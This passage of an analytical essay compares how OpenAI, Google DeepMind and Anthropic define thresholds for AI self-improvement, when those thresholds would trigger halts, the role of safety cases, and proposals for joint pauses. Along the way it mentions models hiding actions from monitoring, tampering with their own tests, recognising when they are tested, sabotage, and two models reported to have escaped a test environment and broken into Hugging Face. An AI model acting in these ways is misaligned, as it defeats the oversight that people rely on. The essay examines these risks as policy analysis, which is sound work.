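| Restart condition | OpenAI has "specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard" |

The lagging indicator is a fivefold acceleration, meaning a generational gain in one fifth of the time it took in 2024. OpenAI's example of such a gain is the step from its reasoning model o1 to its successor o3. One fifth of the time would be about four weeks, which implies a 2024 baseline of about 20 weeks.

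The level below, "High", applies when a model has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. It requires only tighter security, so it is a warning threshold. OpenAI placed GPT-6.2 Astra there in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). OpenAI's next goal is an "automated AI researcher", which would come close to meeting the leading indicator for Critical if it worked well. The success of one of the company's central projects would then trigger a halt, which is the situation the commitment argument is about.

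The restart condition is weaker than it looks. Read literally, it lets OpenAI resume work once it has written down a standard for safeguards. Elsewhere OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk while a Critical model is under development, so a written standard alone should not be enough, but OpenAI also judges whether the safeguards are sufficient.

Under a separate clause, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in an area if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has built or released a High or Critical system there without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer". The clause doesn't mention the halt, but the halt lasts only until a standard for safeguards exists, so a lower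 standard could end it sooner. A lab will also most want to be released from its promise when a rival advances, so the clause weakens the rule when, according to the commitment argument, it should be strong. OpenAI could answer that a promise to halt while a less careful rival pulls ahead would be hard to believe anyway.

### Whether the 2025 text still applies

The April 2025 text was still in force in early December 2026, though OpenAI had said it would replace that text. In May 2026 the company added its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. The framework describes a top tier for loss of control, in which a model outperforms the most expert people on most complex projects and can hide its actions from monitoring. OpenAI also promises in the framework not to deploy a model if the remaining risk is unacceptable.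 In its announcement, OpenAI called the April 2025 text "the foundation" of its approach.

In the 2025 text, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached a Critical level, but Astra's possible Critical rating for hacking came before the update. On August 18, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to "evolve" the framework. In late September it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices", according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, still assesses models against the High level for self-improvement.

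The Critical level for hacking carries the same instruction to halt further development, yet OpenAI, despite some pauses, kept working on Astra under stricter security. OpenAI began to define those stricter requirements within days, so it could argue that it met the restart condition almost as soon as the rule applied. It could interpret the rule for self-improvement the same way.

### Google DeepMind's version

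The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets two thresholds for machine-learning research. A model reaches one when its use in AI development has made AI progress substantially faster than the historical rate. It reaches the other when it could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost.

The second level is easier to picture than OpenAI's "superhuman" agent, and a model would probably reach it sooner, since replacing a competent team doesn't require outdoing the best scientists. The first level has no number, so it is looser than OpenAI's factor of 5. The main difference is that OpenAI's threshold calls for a halt, at least on paper, while Google DeepMind's thresholds are warnings. When a model crosses one, Google DeepMind calls for stronger protection against theft of the model and a review of a safety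 case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough for its intended use, before release or large-scale internal use. A failed review could keep the model from being widely used, but crossing the threshold does not in itself stop research.

### How much progress would pass before a halt

*OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a May 2026 post on the forum LessWrong by a supporter of fixed thresholds, argues that OpenAI's threshold would apply too late, that nobody could measure it, and that OpenAI would be judging itself.

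The critic estimates that about three years of normal progress would occur before the lagging indicator triggered a halt. The post takes "several months" to mean six and assumes that progress jumps straight from its normal speed to five times that speed. Six months at that speed would produce 30 months of normal progress, or two and a half years. If "several" meant three, the figure would be 15 months.

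But this estimate is too low because it assumes a sudden jump. If the acceleration factor instead climbed from 1 to 5 over a year, growing by the same percentage each month, that year would bring (5 − 1)/ln 5 ≈ 2.5 years of progress. The six months at full speed would add another 2.5, so the halt would come after about five years of progress in 18 months. Going by OpenAI's example, the final six months would include six steps as large as the one from o1 to o3.

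A single fast generation might be luck, and the drug trials show how easily one early look can mislead, so there is good reason to wait for several months of data. But waiting is riskier here than in a trial. At an acceleration factor of 5, each extra month spent ruling out a false alarm allows as much progress as five months at the old rate. At the factor of 2 that Anthropic once used, six months of waiting would allow a year's worth.

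The leading indicator, a model that outdoes the best human researchers, might appear months before its work showed up in the pace of new releases, so a halt based on it could avoid much of the delay. The critic therefore goes a little too far in saying the indicator can be ignored because it comes too late. The harder problem is that OpenAI names no test for it. The headings of the GPT-6.2 system card include evaluations for Critical abilities in biology and hacking, but the self-improvement headings go only as far as High.

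### Whether anyone could measure it

OpenAI has not defined a generational improvement or explained how to tell whether two such improvements are equivalent. The critic adds that a fivefold speed-up might be indistinguishable from noise. As evidence, the critic cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI of how long better algorithms take to double the efficiency of pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. The 95% confidence interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, a threefold range.

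Those figures don't quite support the conclusion. If two independent estimates, one from before a speed-up and one from after, each had that degree of uncertainty, a fivefold increase in the pace of progress would give an expected difference with a Z-value of about 3.9, well past the usual 1.96. For a doubling it would be only about 1.7. The critic may still be right in practice, because a few months of new data would give a much rougher estimate than the years of data behind Epoch's. But two of the complaints conflict, since a lower boundary would call for a halt sooner, but a speed-up of that size would be harder to distinguish from chance.

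The complaint about self-certification is easier to check. In the system card for GPT-5.5, an earlier model, OpenAI named outside evaluators for biology and hacking, but the critic found none for self-improvement. The framework calls for outside testing of dangerous capabilities only if OpenAI decides a deployment warrants it.

### The proposal to halt at two months

The critic's alternative is to halt when METR's 50% time horizon passes two months, with an independent body making the determination. To find a model's time horizon, METR gives it tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long skilled people need for each one. It then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures:

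P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and b describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The horizon h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, because the fraction equals ½ when t = h. This length is measured in a person's working time, so a model with a two-month horizon might finish in a day a task that would take a person two months.

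This proposal fills several gaps in OpenAI's rule. The measurement already exists, the boundary is a number, and the party that decides doesn't sell AI models. A halt could also come before several months of faster progress. The post doesn't include a schedule of checks or a condition for restarting, and its author notes that nobody has defined the safeguards that would justify going further.

The reason given for the two-month threshold is that a good researcher without AI takes about that long to write a paper that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, will accept. But the ability to write such papers is weak evidence of danger, because NeurIPS accepts thousands of them a year and most have no visible effect on the pace of AI progress. A model could write them without speeding up its own development much, so a halt at two months might be a false alarm.

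The halt could just as easily come late. Labs can break a long project into short tasks for agents while people handle the planning, as the leading labs already do. METR's tasks also tend to have clear, checkable answers, whereas much of research consists of choosing what to work on. A model could reach a two-month horizon on tasks like METR's and still be poor at making those choices. And most of METR's tasks take people far less than two months, so METR may not be able to measure a horizon that long.

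The critic expected the line to be "roughly, hopefully" two years away, with the horizon doubling every three and a half months. At that rate, the horizon would grow by a factor of about 116 in two years. METR counts a month as roughly 167 working hours, which puts the two-month line at 334 hours and implies a starting horizon of under three hours. But METR had already measured a horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The forecast makes more sense if the critic counted every hour in two calendar months, about 1,460, which implies a starting horizon of nearly 13 hours. From that starting point, a horizon of two working months is less than 17 months away. To leave no room for interpretation, a rule would need to define "month" as either working hours or calendar hours.

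### Whether an arbitrary line is better than none

The obvious objection to all such proposals is that nobody yet knows the right test. In its September report, OpenAI describes its efforts to measure AI-driven research as "still preliminary." A lab that halts on a bad test may lose months of useful work, including safety research, and its next threshold will be harder to defend.

The critic concedes that two months is "somewhat arbitrary" but insists that the principle of "a concrete precommitment" is not. Much ordinary regulation also relies on somewhat arbitrary limits. No driver becomes dangerous at exactly one mile an hour over the speed limit, yet a posted limit does more than an instruction to drive sensibly. Medical statistics offers a closer parallel. The conventional 5% false-positive risk has no deep justification, but Pocock's lymphoma trial showed that it protects a result if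 the researchers settle on their boundary before they see the data.

This defence works better for the choice of number than for the choice of what to measure. A lab that chooses a factor of 3 when 4 would have been ideal halts somewhat early, but a lab that tracks the wrong thing, as a rule based on extra heartbeats would have done in CAST, may never halt, or may halt for no reason. An arbitrary threshold is also the easiest kind to dispute once it becomes burdensome, because the people who set it have admitted that it could have been set elsewhere.

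OpenAI's leaders now accept part of the case. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Labs would have to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each threshold. They suggested perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as the common measure. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. Perplexity is easy to compute, but how it relates to the speed of AI research is an open question.

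Uncertainty about the test is a reason to plan for revisions, and a lab can do that without giving up its commitment by following the practice of clinical trials. Investigators may amend a protocol, but they are expected to do so before they see the results the change would affect. A lab could similarly allow itself to improve its threshold only while its models are clearly below it. OpenAI did not promise to revise its hacking threshold until a model had apparently crossed it. It still has time to revise the one for self-improvement, since it rated Astra High, not Critical, in November.

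## The case for judgement, safety cases and published risk reports

Anthropic published the first lab policy with fixed thresholds in 2023 and withdrew the policy's central promise in February 2026. The company had come to think that nobody could say far enough ahead which test results should stop the work, or which safeguards should let it resume. People who share this view want a lab to weigh the evidence as it arrives and argue publicly, every few months, that its risks are acceptable.

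### What the early versions promised

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. It grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). If a model had a dangerous new ability, Anthropic would hold it back until the next level of safeguards was ready. The company described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, so it had promised to stop for the most capable models without settling what would allow it to resume.

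Anthropic began replacing fixed tests with arguments long before 2026. In version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024, it stopped relying on tests named in advance and instead required its staff to make "an affirmative case" that a model was far enough below each threshold. It also changed what happened when a model became able to copy itself and survive without human help. Crossing that threshold had automatically raised the required safeguards, but now it only prompted more testing.

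After the first year, Anthropic had some reason to want more flexibility. Version 1.0 required a full round of tests every three months, and Anthropic found that this pushed its teams to test often rather than thoroughly. It extended the interval to six months. In its notes on the change, it admitted that it had finished one round three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out everything a model could do. A rushed test that underrates a model is worse than a careful one that finishes three days late, even though it looks bad for a lab to relax a deadline it has missed.

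### Why Anthropic withdrew the promise

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's RSP took effect on February 24, 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund for the research centre GovAI, calls it the policy's most significant update yet and says the old policy contained a commitment to pause.

Anthropic (2026) said the thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its main example was biology. Claude passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that a novice could build a weapon. The company supported a long trial in a real laboratory to find out. The results were also ambiguous, and AI companies have more powerful models by the time such studies end.

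Anthropic had applied the stricter safeguards anyway, as a precaution. It complained that its uncertainty gave it a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would serve as a public warning, but it found few people willing to respond when a threshold only might have been crossed.

The company also doubted that it could meet the higher levels alone. It cited a report by RAND, an American research institute, on protecting models from theft. RAND judged that security able to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have kept its promise by defining ASL-4 loosely enough to pass, but it argued that this would have undermined the policy's intent. It also feared that pausing while less careful rivals continued might make the world less safe.

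The experience with ASL-3, however, is good evidence that a fixed requirement can change what a lab does, at least when the safeguard is achievable and not too expensive. Anthropic credits the old policy with making it build filters that block dangerous questions about biology and chemistry, because it treated those filters as a condition of launching new models. It activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025.

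In Version 3.0, Anthropic tries to keep some of that pressure through a public Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated, nonbinding goals on which it grades its own progress. One goal was to become better at finding jailbreaks (ways to trick a model past its safeguards) than all the outsiders it pays to find them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met this goal on October 6, 2026, almost three months early. So a goal can get a lab to act without a threat to stop work, though Anthropic chose this goal and judged its own success.

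Holden Karnofsky, who had argued for if-then commitments in his 2024 essay, led the rewrite. He acknowledged on LessWrong that many people believed Anthropic had committed to pausing even if its rivals did not, and he held the company responsible for that impression. He pointed out that it had always been free to revise the policy, and argued that some of the old requirements were distorting its safety work. The critics who felt misled had read the promise as Anthropic worded it, but it was never unconditional, because the company had also reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a rival crossed a threshold without equivalent ones.

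The timing of version 3.0 was awkward for Anthropic. Two weeks earlier, on February 10, the company wrote that it was finding it increasingly hard to rule out that its models had crossed the research threshold then in force. A drug company that rewrote its stopping boundary at such a moment would invite suspicion. But the old threshold required Anthropic to identify the main risks from misaligned models and explain how it had reduced them, not to halt, and the company published a report on the risk of sabotage by its latest model anyway.

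### The threshold for automated research

Anthropic has changed its definition of dangerous research automation several times:

| Version | Date | Threshold for AI research |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | A model can significantly advance AI development |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Two levels: a model can fully automate entry-level research, or can dramatically speed up the growth of AI systems |
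| 3.0 | February 2026 | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | The same doubling, now explicitly of progress in AI capabilities and not of researchers' productivity |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | The doubling must also seem likely to lead to further acceleration; faster research that only offsets a slowdown elsewhere does not count |

Versions 3.2 and 3.3 dealt with outside review and biological weapons. Version 3.4 was still the latest in mid-November.

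In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model can meet the threshold by being able to "fully substitute" for all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The alternative is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, for which two conditions must hold:

- Anthropic observes or expects twice the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities. The comparison is both with the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research and with the fastest it has seen without them over at least three generations of models.
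- It is plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for much of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, computing power or general productivity, so that the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

A footnote explains what doubling the rate of progress means. Suppose that in a normal year a lab triples both the computing power it uses and the efficiency of its algorithms, for a 9-fold "effective scale-up". Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for a scale-up of 9 × 9 = 81-fold. An 18-fold scale-up in a year would give an acceleration factor of only ln 18 / ln 9 ≈ 1.3.

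In this example, if computing power still grew 3-fold in a year, AI would have to triple the pace of algorithmic progress to meet the threshold. To reach an 81-fold scale-up, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient that year, equivalent to three years of normal progress (3 × 3 × 3). Doubling the pace would give only a 27-fold scale-up overall, an acceleration factor of 1.5.

The baseline matters as much as the factor. In version 3.0, Anthropic's baseline was average progress from 2018 to 2024. It now also compares progress with the fastest run of three or more model generations developed without much help from AI. If that run was faster than the 2018 to 2024 average, a model that would have crossed the old threshold might not cross the new one. Using at least three generations does, however, prevent one unusually successful model from setting the baseline alone.

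The July revision settled a harder case, in which a chip shortage would have halved the pace of progress but AI agents made up the whole loss. Research is then twice as fast as it would be without AI, but the overall pace hasn't changed. Anthropic doesn't count this as crossing the threshold, because the obstacles might keep cancelling the gains. That is reasonable if the worry is runaway speed. But the shortage could end suddenly, and AI would already be doing much of the research, which would create opportunities for sabotage. Anthropic covers sabotage under a separate threshold.

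Anthropic published this clarification on July 8. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that the company's models had already crossed the threshold by July 15. Even if Anthropic's reasons were sound, clarifying a rule when its models were so close to the threshold makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the new definition is better or just more convenient.

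### What follows when the threshold is crossed

Anthropic does not promise to halt anything merely because it has crossed the threshold. For each threshold in the policy, it lists what it plans to do itself and, separately, what it thinks every leading developer should do. For automated research, its own plans are to:

- carry out ambitious research on protecting its models from the best-resourced attackers;
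- keep central logs of all critical AI development, and use AI to search them for threats from employees or from the models themselves;
- test Claude's behaviour systematically, including by studying its internal workings;
- outperform outside testers at finding jailbreaks;
- publish reports on all this, subject to external review.

According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic told investors on November 10 that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. By then it had started the security research and reached the goal for finding jailbreaks. The firmest new duty is a full external review of any risk report that covers such a model and omits information an outside researcher would need.

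The recommendations for the whole industry are much stricter. Under them, a developer should make a strong argument that nobody could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe, even with the backing of a powerful state. The argument should also cover malicious insiders, including the chief executive, and the possibility that training has given the models dangerous goals. This would be a halting threshold if a developer had to stop whenever it could not make the argument. But Anthropic writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

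The policy's only two promises to delay are in Appendix A, and both depend on competitors. The promises apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those past the research threshold.

If Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon follow, it will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. This is sensible, since a company that is well ahead can stop for a while without letting anyone less careful overtake it.

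The other promise applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make a strong case for safety. Anthropic will then match or exceed their precautions, and delay its work until it does. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that would cost Anthropic no more, the company will make a significant effort to catch up, but won't necessarily delay its work.

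Neither promise to delay applies in a close race with at least one careless rival, which is probably the most dangerous case and may well be the most likely. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November that the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". With so small a gap, Anthropic would struggle to find clear evidence that it was alone, because it can't see its competitors' unreleased models. Anthropic says it would still "strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix doesn't cover, which leaves the decision to its judgement at the time.

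### What Anthropic chose to delay

Anthropic slowed down in the autumn of 2026, although no threshold required it to. It put off pre-training its next model from November until at least January, to secure its models against theft and improve their alignment. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports Amodei as saying that the slowdown led the company to move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. He added that no incident, or credible suspicion of one, prompted the training delay.

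This is the best evidence for relying on judgement. A rule tied to one measurement might never have triggered the delay, and a company that waited until it crossed a threshold would have found those security problems later. But Anthropic also decides when such a delay is long enough. Amodei promised to extend it if he was not satisfied by January, but he did not name a test that the company must pass.

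One of the new measures is closer to a stopping rule. After training any model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. Ambiguous tests matter less here because the company only has to decide which models advance the frontier, not measure an acceleration factor. But the wait ends after 14 days, whatever the tests find in the meantime.

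The 14-day wait is also shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei himself had recommended. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematical statistician Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from a dangerous level of capability. Waits of 14 days would then add at most 84 days in total, compared with about a year and a half for waits of 90 days. Amodei calls the measure an experiment and a "small first step". Anthropic also plans a broader policy framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

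### How the argument for safety works

Under version 3.0 and its successors, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. It describes what its models can do, how they might cause a catastrophe and what precautions it has taken, then explains why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a senior employee, make the final decision.

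Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August shows what such an argument looks like. The part on misaligned models rests on eight claims, including these:

- The models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they hide from testers.
- The misalignment Anthropic knows about is unlikely to do much harm.
- Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that nobody has noticed, is "very unlikely".
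- If it exists, Anthropic is "somewhat likely" to prevent it from causing a catastrophe.

Setting out the claims separately lets a critic challenge a particular one, which is hard to do with a general assurance that a model is safe. An argument can also include evidence that nobody anticipated. A rule that only sets a fixed boundary on research speed would not cover the discovery that a model had tampered with its own tests.

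However, the wording could describe very different levels of risk. Suppose "very unlikely" means a 1% chance of severe misalignment, and "somewhat likely" means a 60% chance that Anthropic would contain it. The chance of severe misalignment that Anthropic fails to contain is then 0.4%. If "very unlikely" means 5% instead, that chance is 2%. A lab that meant to stop at 1% would continue in the first case and halt in the second, even though the report would use the same words.

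The evidence may also be less independent than it looks. Anthropic supports its judgement of "very unlikely" with its experience of earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately designed training to go wrong, a review of the training it actually used, and tests of the models' alignment. Some of these alone support only "somewhat unlikely". Together they support a stronger conclusion if each could catch problems the others miss. A model that recognised when people were testing it could make several of these sources unreliable at once, and Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its argument.

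Publication can also come too late. Anthropic allows itself 30 days to publish an analysis after determining that a model already in use inside the company poses significantly greater research or misalignment risks than earlier ones. It conducts a separate review before internal use, but outsiders see the argument only after that use has begun, and full reports may be up to six months apart.

In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, OpenAI requires the argument earlier in the process. A model needs a safety case and a review before it moves from research to use by OpenAI's staff, and again before release. The consequence of failure is clearer, because if the reviewers don't accept the argument, the model stays where it is until the people who want to move it produce a better one. The review before staff use matters most for self-improvement, because it comes before the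 model can influence its successors. However, neither review limits how fast OpenAI trains new models.

### What would count as a failed argument

An argument for safety will never stop a lab's work if the lab can always repair or reinterpret it. In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic does not say which of its claims must hold for work to continue, or what evidence would make it give one up. It concedes that "one actor's view" of good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. An external reviewer can publish a disagreement, but the policy doesn't require Anthropic to act on it.

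Anthropic may continue work even if it concludes that the risk is high. It can argue that its own models add little to the danger that other developers' models already create. It must then describe its competitors, explain the benefits of continuing and report what it has done to warn the public. If this argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, must approve the report. These requirements make it harder to continue, but the company could admit that its argument for safety had failed and still carry on.

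Amodei offers a simpler test in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He writes that he believes AI can be built safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". How reassuring this is depends on how far one trusts the people making that judgement. Before CAST, well-meaning doctors were just as sure of the drugs that the trial found were killing patients.

A lab could keep the flexibility of a safety case and still decide in advance what evidence would defeat it. For example, a safety case might claim that the lab's usual tests would reveal a misaligned model. To check this, one team could secretly train 10 models with hidden flaws, and another could try to find the flaws with those tests. The lab would announce beforehand that if the testers missed the flaws in three or more models, it would treat the claim as false and stop using its newest model for research.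 If the tests catch 90% of such flaws, this rule would produce a false alarm about 7% of the time. If they catch only half, the lab would discover the weakness about 95% of the time.

Anthropic may already have evidence that would count against it. Pistillo and colleagues reported that standard tests recently failed to distinguish Anthropic's ordinary models from deliberately misaligned ones. A rule like this would have attached a definite consequence to that result, but without one the company can treat the result as a limitation to discuss in its next report.

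The lab chooses which flaws to plant, which weakens the exercise. Crude flaws would make the tests look better than they are, and a flaw that arose by accident in training might be harder to find than any researchers know how to create.

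## The case that only a joint halt is worth making

Both of Anthropic's firm promises to delay depend on what its competitors are doing. Many people at the labs accept the argument behind them: a company that stops alone loses its lead to whoever continues, and the world then faces the same danger from a developer who may be less careful. If that is right, a halt achieves little unless rivals halt too.

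### What a lab gains by stopping alone

Suppose the leading lab is four months ahead of its nearest rival and stops for ten months. For the first four months, nobody has a more advanced model than the leader already had. Then the rival passes it, and the leader is six months behind when its halt ends. The halt has delayed the most advanced AI by only four months. If rivals keep to their old speed, a lone halt causes a delay equal to the length of the halt or the length of the lead, whichever is shorter, so a lab in second place that stops alone causes no delay.

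The leading AI companies have short leads over their rivals. Amodei puts the leading American companies at most a few months apart. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the whole United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

However, one lab's halt may change how fast its rivals move. Some rivals train their models on the outputs of better ones, a practice called distillation, so a leader that also stopped releasing models might slow them down. But customers and researchers might leave a lab that had stopped, and their money and skill would speed up its competitors.

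A lone halt can also reduce risk without delaying anyone else. Suppose each of four labs has an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does so is about 18.5%, and it falls to 14.3% if one lab stops for good. That benefit disappears only if the halt raises the risk at each of the other three labs to about 6.6%, for example because they rush to take the lead it gave up. The fact that other labs will continue is therefore a good argument against stopping alone only if they become more dangerous as a result, or are already much more dangerous than the lab that stopped.

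The labs' conduct suggests that some lone halts are worthwhile. OpenAI paused part of its training in August 2026 and Anthropic put off a training run in November, both without a joint agreement. These short halts gave each company time to fix its own security and safety problems. The argument for acting jointly is much stronger when the aim is to slow the whole field for a year or more.

### Whether rivals would follow

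In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, asked all labs to pause their largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no lab paused. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, attributes this to each lab's doubt that the others would follow. But the labs' response in 2023 is weak evidence of how they would respond in 2026, because many of their leaders may have thought a pause unnecessary at the time.

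Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' position to a well-known problem in game theory. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by continuing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both stopped. The table shows one lab's gains in such a case, in arbitrary units:

| | Rival halts | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
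| Lab halts | 3 | 0 |
| Lab continues | 4 | 1 |

Suppose instead that racing ahead alone is worth only 2 to the lab, because its leaders fear the technology as much as they want the lead. If the rival halts with probability p, halting is worth 3p on average and continuing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so halting is better whenever p is above one half. If racing ahead alone is worth 4, as in the table, continuing is worth 1 + 3p, which is always more than the 3p from halting.

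This difference determines what a joint halt needs. If racing alone is worth 2, the labs only need good evidence that their rivals will stop. If it is worth 4, they also need a penalty for racing alone, and in this example a penalty of more than 1 would be enough to make mutual restraint stable. Anthropic says it expects it would slow down if the other leading developers verifiably did the same, which fits the first case. But it also calls the incentive to "defect quietly" enormous, which fits the second.

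### From Anthropic's proposal to a common position

In its June 2026 essay, Anthropic asked for the option of a pause but did not announce one. It promised research and meetings on how to create that option. It wrote that a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, each able to check that the others had stopped. It cited the treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range nuclear missiles as evidence that rivals can set up such checks, though it noted that the inspection arrangements and the trust behind them had taken decades to build. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*, no other company had agreed to join at that point.

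Support spread in July, after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On July 28, employees of the leading labs published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They said that the labs were close to automating AI research, that capabilities might advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

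The signatories did not ask any company to slow down, and their statement contained no threshold. According to Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, "they don't want a pause" but want to be able to have one later (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the signature list in *Pacing the Frontier* on the first day, when it had 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous, and the total later passed 1,300. The signatories included Amodei and four of Anthropic's other co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's AI chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind.

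The signatories only partly agreed with one another. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because a plan would be better than a panicked reaction. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, preferred that labs design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in.

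By September several of the companies' leaders had gone further. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, wrote that OpenAI wanted governments to set shared safety standards for when development should slow or stop, and that safety should come first if labs could not meet those standards without slowing the growth of capabilities. He wanted Congress to make safety requirements mandatory and independent assessors to check the labs, but he did not say which institution could order a slowdown. He also repeated OpenAI's promise to slow down on its own when necessary. Pachocki, quoted by Sloan (2026) in *Pacing consensus*, hoped voluntary slowdowns would "become commonplace" until shared standards existed.

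Three days after Lehane's post, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that labs must slow the rate at which they improve their models. Within nine hours, the heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the chair of Google DeepMind had endorsed the idea (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to start without waiting for the government, and wrote that refusing would show that they wanted rules that protected them from competition. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf raised the related worry that the call came from the company then winning the race. A joint slowdown tends to preserve the existing ranking, so the leader gives up less by agreeing than a lab that hopes to catch up.

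### A failed test that stops everyone

The researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett worked out a more specific scheme in 2023. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, sets out its five steps:

1. Evaluators test each advanced model for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and fine-tuning it. The developer also stops developing and deploying similar models, and publishes no related research.
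3. The other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. Researchers investigate the dangerous capability and put safeguards in place.
5. Work resumes when the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

This proposal contains most of a stopping rule, including a broad action and a restart condition. It also gives a lab's managers less reason to hide a failed test or avoid testing, because rivals would have to stop too. Under a rule that binds only one lab, that lab would lose its lead if it failed.

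But under a shared rule, one lab's false alarm halts every lab. Suppose a test wrongly fails a safe model 2% of the time. A lab that runs four independent tests a year has about an 8% chance of halting itself needlessly. If five labs each run four tests and any failure stops them all, the chance of a needless halt is about 33% a year. A second, independent test before step 3 would bring that below 1%, though the other labs would keep working until the result came in.

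The word "similar" could cause more trouble. A lab will know little about its rivals' unreleased models, and every lab that receives a warning will have a reason to argue that its model is different. A lab that is far behind may have no similar model, so it can keep working and catch up while the leaders investigate.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, which differ in what obliges a lab to stop. Felstead assesses how far each would expose the labs to American antitrust law:

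| Version | What obliges a lab to pause | Antitrust exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure only | Little, because each lab decides for itself |
| Pausing agreement | A contract among the labs to commission tests, report failures and pause | Considerable |
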